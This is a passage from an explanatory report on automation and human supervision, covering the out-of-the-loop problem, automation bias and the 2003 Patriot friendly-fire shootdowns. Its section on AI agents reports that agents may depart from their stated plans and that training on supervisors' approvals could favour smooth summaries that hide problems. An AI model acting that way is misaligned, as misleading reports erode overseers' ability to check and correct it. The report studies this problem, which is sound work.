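Operators also get worse at tasks they no longer perform. Bainbridge described how plant operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature. Experienced operators did it smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot, corrected too far and overshot again. The timing and size of corrections are the parts of a physical skill that fade most without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner.

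An operator who is out of practice also has trouble interpreting how the robot responds to the controls. If the robot swerves after the operator takes the joystick, it may have a damaged track, or the operator may have pushed too hard, and the operator has to work out which while correcting the swerve.

Knowledge fades as well. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice, because trainees who learn theory without practical exercises will understand little of it and remember less.

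### The takeover comes at the worst time

These losses matter most when the operator has to take over, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the situation is likely to need unusual actions. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to leave the operator with less skill and, suddenly, far more to do.

Automation can also hide a fault until it is severe. An automatic controller works by cancelling out deviations, so it may also cancel out the early signs of a failure. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Boeing 747 airliner over the Pacific. One engine was gradually failing, but the autopilot compensated and the crew did not realise. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and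 fell thousands of feet, and the pilots recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the water.

Kaber and Endsley tested whether dividing the work differently between person and computer would help. Thirty students used a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre. The computer helped at one of ten levels. Kaber and Endsley measured the students' awareness by freezing the simulation at random moments and asking them about it. They simulated breakdowns by switching the task to manual control for a minute at a time.

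Automation helped, since students let more boxes reach the centre under manual control than at any other level. But they dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also proposed strategies, perhaps because considering its proposals was extra work. Bainbridge cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which people made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

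In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Too few experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by performance, then measured how closely the two rankings matched. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern. Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. If the more automated condition is better in one pair and worse in two, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33.

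| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and reduce effort but worsen recovery and awareness. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the farther it falls.

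The effect of automation on awareness is less settled than the average suggests. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, showed no pattern in four and rose in two. The two experiments in which it rose came from Endsley and Kaber, who are among the researchers most closely associated with the out-of-the-loop problem.

The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them, with an average tau of −0.90 for recovery. This suggests that when recovery from failure matters a great deal, a robot should show its operator the possible routes and let the operator choose. But only two of the six experiments in that group measured recovery, so the figure is weak support for a general design rule. Onnasch and colleagues also found no moderate level of automation that gave the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

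### Complacency, automation bias and disuse

Operators can misjudge automation in several ways. Complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works, as when an operator does not look at the video as the robot approaches a stairwell. Automation bias means relying without good reason on what a system reports or recommends. An operator with this bias accepts a "room clear" message even though the video shows someone's foot behind a door. Disuse means ignoring or switching off a system that would have helped, as when an operator turns off the obstacle detector after hearing too many false warnings.

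Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. Non-pilots used a simple flight simulator with three tasks: keeping the aircraft on target, managing fuel and watching for engine faults. They detected more than 70 percent of the faults when they did all three tasks by hand, but far fewer when automation watched the engines and they had to catch its failures. This drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

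This suggests that complacency is more a way of dividing limited attention than a form of laziness. If an automated monitor almost never misses a fault, a busy person will sensibly look elsewhere most of the time, and this causes a problem only on the rare occasions when the monitor does miss one. The finding also bears on the plan to have one operator run several robots, since the operator would have to divide attention among them.

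Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not report it. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found errors of commission among professional pilots. In a simulator, every pilot who received a false automated warning of an engine fire shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine on such a warning alone.

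Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied automation bias in a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected the results.

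Horowitz and Kahn did not set how much each participant knew about AI, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain the difference. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their decisions. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a brief introduction to AI will make operators more careful.

People seem to rely more on automated advice when a task is hard. Participants in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) sorted shapes with an automated cue, and they were more likely to seek its help, and more influenced by it, on hard tasks. Invalid cues then made them less efficient than valid ones did. In a second experiment, reliable cues, unreliable cues and no cues came in random order, and the benefit of automation on hard tasks was less apparent. An operator whose robot recognises objects well indoors but badly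 in smoke faces a similar mix of reliable and unreliable advice.

Disuse also occurs, though researchers have given it less attention. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. Gouraud and colleagues mention power-plant operators who avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing". The captain of the McCain had a similar complaint and put his steering into backup manual mode after repeated false alarms.

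Operators can learn to ignore even a good detector if most of its warnings are false. Suppose a robot scans 10,000 people, ten of whom are armed. It correctly flags 99 percent of the armed people and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will produce about 10 correct warnings and 100 false ones, so an operator who dismisses every warning will be right about ten times out of eleven. With a slightly worse detector, operators would be even more tempted to dismiss warnings. Their trust also tends to fall sharply after the first failure they notice, and to recover slowly.

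Warnings about overtrust can therefore do harm if they only make operators more distrustful. Operators need to know when their particular robot is likely to be right, which depends on understanding how it works and where it fails. Few operators can work that out under time pressure.

### Supervising AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities a supervisor needs.

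An agent may ask its user to approve one action after another. Most requests are harmless, so users begin to approve them without reading closely. Software companies and researchers call this approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, explanations and records faster than anyone can review them. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced programmers supervising coding agents saved time by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts are reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

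Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge could not have discussed, which arises because developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count the approvals as success, training may favor smooth summaries over ones that expose problems. Supervisors would then find it even harder to judge the agent. A military robot would face this danger only if its developers used operators' approvals in training, for example if it learned from operators' decisions to accept or reject its targets.

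The paper is an argument and a review, and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence is only distantly related to supervision. For example, it cites early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, from which we can infer little about whether a soldier can catch a robot's mistake. The evidence on approval fatigue and programmers' shortcuts is more relevant, though part of it comes from users' own reports.

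Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person is still trying to follow. They also think agents are improving too fast for people's habits to catch up. This forecast is plausible, but only studies that follow supervisors over months could test it.

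Recent experiments on military tasks have had mixed results. In *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* (2025), only some participants relied too heavily on the automated help. The paper compares this result with an earlier submarine simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which software drew lines to help people interpret other vessels' movements. The lines lowered scores on a standard measure of situation awareness but improved some of the judgments people had to make, so a commander might accept them for some tasks but not others.

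### Students and trained crews

Most of the evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks. Of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, only three used experts. The trade-off did not look different in those three, but three experiments are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

Other research on professionals suggests that experience reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, considerably fewer experienced air-traffic controllers noticed a conflict between aircraft when their conflict-warning device failed than when they had worked without it. Adding a second person may not help much, since researchers have found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that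 automation had missed. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were trained soldiers working in teams.

Some researchers doubt that laboratory results can predict performance in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of studies in the 2014 analysis reasonable, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behavior emerges from many interactions. They think designers should therefore study complex systems directly rather than extrapolate from small experiments. Research on cars gives this caution some support. Merat and colleagues (2019) noted that people commonly said automation would make drivers less able to intervene, but that no concrete evidence yet showed this. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the earlier findings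 as mixed.

Physical measurements can also be hard to interpret. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* (2024), people's eyelids drooped slightly and their pupils shrank under high automation, which the paper interprets as a sign that they were becoming lax. But their eyelids also drooped when they received cues through two senses instead of one, even though their awareness was higher then. Drooping eyelids alone therefore don't show that they were paying less attention.

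Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the problem, because trained crews know their equipment and have strong reasons to stay alert. But the experiments may also understate it. Kaber and Endsley's students faced three breakdowns in ten minutes, so they were unlikely to forget that the automation might fail. A crew might go months without a serious failure, which gives them far more reason to stop expecting one.

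Skill decay is particularly hard to reproduce in a forty-minute session because skills fade over a much longer time. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were working well partly because their supervisors had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. An army faces the same problem when the soldiers who learned to drive its robots by joystick retire and their replacements have only watched the robots drive themselves.

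## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

The US Army's early Patriot air-defence crews controlled engagements largely by hand. By the time the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, two decades of upgrades had gradually turned crews into supervisors of a computer. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Armed forces call mistaken attacks on their own side or its allies fratricide.

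British and American boards of inquiry, a Pentagon advisory panel and a team from the Army Research Laboratory investigated the shootdowns. Some of their findings are still classified, but the public reports describe what the operators could see and what the Army had taught them to do.

### From radar track to launch

Two soldiers control a Patriot battery's missiles from a compartment on the back of a truck. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It compares the object's speed and flight path with stored criteria for different threats. It also sends a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The computer then displays a symbol that shows how it has classified the object, such as an unknown aircraft or an enemy ballistic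 missile. An operator who doubts the symbol can select it to see more data, such as the object's speed.

In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the mode's rules for engaging targets came from that system. Patriots operate lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a computer has far more chances to misidentify what it detects. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because it could not handle ambiguous cases, and the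 Army at first told crews not to use it.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scuds arrived too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. Despite the failure at Dhahran and anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war confident in automatic mode. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

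### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down the second. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was heading straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. They fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing its pilot and navigator.

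The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were very broad because programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Two forms of IFF might have identified the Tornado. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form, was working, but the aircraft did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted form, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The board considered the missing codes a contributory factor too, though a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled both modes.

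The crew also knew little about what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had known more.

The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the board. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments, but the board's deserves more weight because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

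If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early, trust the system, and recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

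Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the computer's mistake. The Tornado may have been one of these, since the board describes the crew as launching the missile. In that case the crew were in the loop and could have held fire, but very little on their screens suggested that they should.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The computer could still choose a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

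On 2 April a ballistic missile track appeared near Karbala, in central Iraq. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so under the improvised safeguard the order also allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher did. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

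Central Command's summary, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on this point and says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary, one battery mistook White's aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which labelled it as one. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Nobody objected because each report made the others more confident.

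When two Patriot batteries both identified an aircraft as a missile, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each battery had a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking a particular aircraft for a missile, and their errors were independent, both would make that mistake only once in 10,000 times. But the batteries had the same kind of radar and software, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

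Patriot operators saw false missile tracks on their screens before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station, describes the tracks appearing repeatedly while the station's crew was embedded in Kuwait with the battalion that later killed White. On one occasion, an employee of Raytheon, which made the Patriot, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly downed a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had found similar problems, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

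Investigators disagree about whether the track on 2 April was a real aircraft or a false target. In Central Command's version, the operators were looking at White's F/A-18, but the summary does not explain how they confused it with a much faster missile. Hawley's version accounts for this by attributing the track to electromagnetic interference. He says that there was no incoming missile, and that the Patriot missile flew towards the false target, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

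The operators could probably have caught the error from the track's speed if the computer had mislabelled a real aircraft. If it had instead built a track out of interference, the speed might have looked right for a missile. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so it may never be clear which error occurred.

Operators sometimes overruled the computer. According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the system at a battery about 100 miles to the south began showing the second F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time to check the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw 15 ballistic missiles on screen at once. Its officers had authority to fire and had lost contact with the command centre, but by then they distrusted the system and did not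 fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the director and crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war, but luckily no more Iraqi missiles came.

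### Two in eleven or three in twelve

Hawley puts the Patriot's fratricide rate at 18 percent: US units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel, counted nine missile engagements and three fratricide incidents, which gives a rate of 3 in 12, or 25 percent.

In the third incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to it, according to Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. There were no US casualties. CBS News described the loss of the F/A-18 as the third known time that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, which makes sense if the radar lock counts as a failure. But the battery did not fire, so the incident does not belong in a rate of mistaken launches. The better figure for that rate is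 18 percent, although 11 engagements are too few to make it precise.

Neither percentage measures how often the system mistook an aircraft for a missile. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriots shot down one aircraft for about every 20,500 flights. The Board estimated that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The share of launches that hit friendly aircraft was high mainly because Iraq fired so few missiles. If Iraq had fired 200 and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 1 percent of engagements.

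The Defense Science Board concluded that automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when most things on the screen are hostile and crews have no time to examine them. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so crews usually had more to gain from checking than from firing quickly.

### Undisciplined automation and automation misuse

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's head of air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be alert at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing staff and watching crews train. It concluded that the problem began years earlier with the system's designers.

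Hawley calls the designers' part in the shootdowns "undisciplined automation", which means automating functions without enough regard for how this affects the people who must supervise them. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how the Patriot's developers automated everything they could and left operators to supervise the result. They paid little attention to whether people could supervise it, how to train them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

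Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and little information about it reached training courses or tactical manuals. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could. The Pentagon had invested $3 billion since 1991 in improving the Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley says the Army reduced the crews' training and experience over the same period.

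The second part of the diagnosis is that crews misused automation, by which Hawley mainly means that they showed the automation bias psychologists had found in laboratories. Soldiers had practised fixed drills, and their commanders had told them to trust the system. Some held key posts despite having little experience. The Army's own board thought the Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard.

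Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Operators who cannot judge the computer's recommendation will approve whatever it proposes, so the choice between automatic and semi-automatic mode makes little difference. The Tornado shootdown fits this claim well. But the battery that spared the second F/A-18 had presumably received similar training, so poorly trained operators do not always defer to the computer. Its officers also had time to check. When 15 missiles appeared on the other battery's screens the next day, its crew had a recent and terrible reason to doubt them.

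Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator told him that it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Army published a version only in 2005, which makes the prediction harder to check. A Defense Science Board task force provides better support for his criticism. It finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team first reported, and also criticised largely automatic operation and training that taught crews to trust the software.

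The Board gave at least as much weight to equipment. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". A working transponder would have saved the Tornado whatever the crew's training. Hawley's diagnosis therefore only partly explains why the computer went wrong, though it explains much better why the people supervising it did not notice.

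McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, offers a way to combine these explanations by analysing the Tornado's loss with a method developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Leveson's model, accidents usually happen when a controller's picture of a process no longer matches the process, even if no component has failed. The Patriot crew thought a missile was approaching, and the IFF fault, the broad criteria, the missing communications and their training all supported that belief.

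### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, which can do much the same things. Aegis crews activate sets of rules called doctrines.

| What the computer does | Patriot | Aegis | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the track's data | Manual identification | Manual identification | Decides what the object is |
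| Labels the track | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine | Decides whether to engage |
| Picks out threatening targets | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Orders each engagement |
| Fires at targets that meet set criteria | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Can halt the engagement |

The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning and advises crews to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact. Aegis crews can also turn on identification rules separately or together, whereas Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.

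A preference for human judgment did not prevent the Vincennes disaster, in which Aegis supplied accurate data and the crew misread it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can rely too much on either human judgment or automation, and that stress can undermine both approaches. The comparison shows that similar machines can leave operators with quite different jobs, but not which service's approach is safer, because the systems faced different threats and each service's record includes only a handful of disasters. The training manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it may reflect its lessons. Even then, it told crews with little time and no correct IFF reply to assume that a contact was hostile. A crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado.

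The Navy has since had a friendly-fire incident much like the Patriot shootdowns. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. The ships were under attack from Yemen's Houthi movement and had already shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's combat centre could not help him regain it. The article also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Gettysburg had far more people than a Patriot van to interpret its radar, but they did not correct the captain in time.

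### Requiring consent

The Army replaced the standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. Readying a launcher therefore no longer amounts to firing it, as it did for the tactical director on 2 April. Hawley considers the change a step back from fully automated engagement.

Weapon Safe would have done less to protect the Tornado if the Patriot crew did choose to fire. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) set a higher standard called positive human control, which requires operators to consciously think through whether to shoot or hold fire. An operator who presses the consent button because the symbol is red meets the software's requirement but not this standard. Hawley accepts that crews still need automatic operation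 when many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

The Army also tried to give someone a better view of the situation before the decision to fire. A software upgrade tested in 2006 came with a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the batteries. Planners had accepted that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone.

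The unit completed its training events before the test without reaching the required standard. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that cause them were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. Because the crews were poorly prepared, nobody could tell how much of the trouble came from the operators and how much from the software or the new centre. The request to release the upgrade nevertheless largely ignored these problems.

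### Training for expertise

Hawley's team was mildly surprised that each design change required more training, because operators needed to know when to use a new control and how it affected the rest of the system.

The team therefore asked for expertise rather than more of the usual training. A drill might teach a crew the steps to follow when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appears on the display. To build expertise, instructors might show the crew the same symbol with an IFF failure, a suspiciously low speed and a position on a route that friendly aircraft use to return to base, and ask them to justify firing or waiting. The instructors would then go over the crew's reasoning and give them a harder case. Psychologists call this deliberate practice. The Defense Science Board also wanted confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises".

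Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried the method on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit, with experienced operators as instructors. Hawley says the results were positive, but his article gives no figures, and the people who designed the training also ran the demonstration. Afterwards, the Army let units acquire the extra training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

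The Army's personnel practices limited what training could achieve. Hawley estimates that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army routinely moved soldiers on before then, so a battery could train a good crew and soon have to start again with beginners. Fighting two wars caused some of this turnover, and ordinary career rules caused much of it.

The Army's procedures also made training problems easier to ignore than hardware faults. If a test exposed a hardware fault, the programme's managers had to submit a plan to fix it, and an evaluator tracked their progress. But the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training.

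Most of the evidence on these repairs comes from Hawley, who had spent years arguing for them. There is some outside support from J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who concluded from a later user test that the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley reported in 2017 that several changes had lasted. The Army accepted that the Patriot was sometimes wrong, had added oversight of firing decisions, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made training substantially longer or adopted the new methods, and operators still changed jobs before becoming proficient. The Air Force still had to authorise every shot. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews still made the kind of mistakes that had destroyed the Tornado and the F/A-18.

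## Why do operators misread what their robots are doing?

A Patriot crew sees aircraft only as symbols on a screen. Ground robot operators usually have live video, which can also mislead them, even though it seems to show events more directly.

*Making Unmanned Ground Vehicles Operate More Autonomously* (Mobility Engineering, 2011) gives an example from David Bruemmer, a roboticist formerly at the Idaho National Laboratory. Operators at a radioactive site wanted a robot to go through a doorway that looked clear on the video, but the robot would not go in. They repeatedly tried to steer it through by hand, and each time its software resisted. This "fight for control" ended only when the operators switched from the video to a simple three-dimensional drawing of the walls, which showed that the doorway was too narrow for the robot.

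The robot had stopped for a good reason, but the video would have looked the same if a faulty sensor had stopped it. The article gives no date or place for the incident, and by then Bruemmer worked for 5D Robotics, which designed software for controlling robots. The story therefore cannot show how common such struggles are, although the Idaho researchers saw similar ones in their tests.

### Two views of the same doorway

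A doorway can confuse an operator even when the robot fits through it. As the robot approaches, the door frame slides out of the camera's view and the next room fills the screen, so the operator may think the robot is already through. But its laser and sonar still detect the frame. *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005) describes software that slows a robot near an obstacle and stops it about two inches short. The screen then shows a blockage in front of the robot, even though the video shows an empty room.

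Video also leaves a lot to each operator's interpretation. In October 2007, soldiers at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri drove a robot by remote control through the same surroundings and sketched maps of what they found. Their sketches did not look like maps of the same place, as Nielsen, Gertman and colleagues (2008) report in *Evaluating Robot Technologies as Tools to Explore Radiological and Other Hazardous Environments*.

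Nielsen and colleagues add that a poor radio link can start a fight for control, because operators lose track of which commands have reached the robot. For example, an operator might push the joystick left, see nothing happen and push again. If both commands arrive together, the robot turns too far, and the operator may blame its software.

Operators can also misjudge how a robot has interpreted an order. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) gives the example of a soldier who tells robots to watch a shed behind a building. The shed may be missing from the robots' map, or they may not have mapped that area yet. Unless the screen shows where the robots have placed the shed, the soldier could believe they are watching it when they are watching something else.

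### Hidden reasons and hidden limits

At first, the Idaho robots automatically started a routine to free themselves when they got stuck. In an early test, this confused some participants, who fought the robot for control. The team changed the software so that the robot asked permission first, which also told the operator what the next movement was for.

A plainly named function can still be hard to predict. Bruemmer gives the example of a "follow" command. One robot might plan its path on a map, which works well when nothing around it moves, while another might react to obstacles as they appear, which works better in changing surroundings. A soldier who knows only that the robot will follow her can't tell what it will do when a car pulls out between them. Bruemmer thinks operators don't need to know how the software reasons, as long as they can roughly predict the result. He also says roboticists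 often try to hide their robots' limits and would do better to state them clearly.

Some limits stay hidden because developers never notice them. Marble, Few and Bruemmer (2005) complain in *I Want What You've Got* that designers often serve as test users for their own robots. Designers know how the system works, so their results show roughly the best performance anyone could expect and don't reveal the difficulties other people would have.

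Even an honest description can mislead people about what a robot can do. *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools* (Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot that took pictures of people at a computer graphics conference in 2002. At first, a graduate student explained its navigation and face-detection software to visitors. They understood the technology but not what the robot was for, and some stomped off when it rolled away as they tried to get it to detect their faces. Once the team called it an "event photographer", visitors understood its movements and stood still for it. But they also began to wave and speak to it, as they would to a human photographer. The robot could not respond to either, and some visitors left convinced that it was ignoring them.

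### One joystick, five modes

Many robots have several modes, which divide the work differently between the robot and its operator. The Idaho software had five, and the same push on the joystick could have a different effect in each:

| Mode | Who steers | Effect of pushing the joystick forward |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator | The robot drives forward, even into a wall |
| Safe | The operator | The robot drives forward but stops before it hits anything |
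| Shared | The robot, with directions from the operator | The robot leaves its own route for as long as the operator steers |
| Collaborative tasking | The robot, towards a goal that the operator sets | None until the robot has finished the task |
| Autonomous | The robot | None |

An operator who forgets which mode the robot is in, or does not know what the mode does, will misread its behavior. Researchers call this mode confusion. In safe mode, for example, the robot stops when the operator lets go of the joystick, but in shared mode it keeps following its own route. An operator who mistakes shared mode for safe mode may let go to stop the robot and find that it keeps moving. The crew of the McCain had similar trouble with a steering mode whose effects they did not fully understand.

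Extra modes also give the operator another decision to make. Bruemmer and colleagues say that operators often do not realise when they should change modes, and cannot predict how doing so will affect the robot's performance. Nielsen and colleagues say that choosing well takes a very good understanding of the system, and that the people who most need the robot's help are the least likely to have it. The three experiments in the 2005 Idaho paper cannot show how often modes confuse people, because each participant used only one mode.

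### Do people prefer a weaker robot that they can predict?

Bruemmer and colleagues concluded in 2007 that practitioners would rather use an inefficient tool they understand and trust than an efficient one they do not. A trade magazine presents this as the result of a series of experiments. But the 2007 chapter describes no test in which people chose between two such robots, and the sentence after the conclusion begins "If this is indeed the case".

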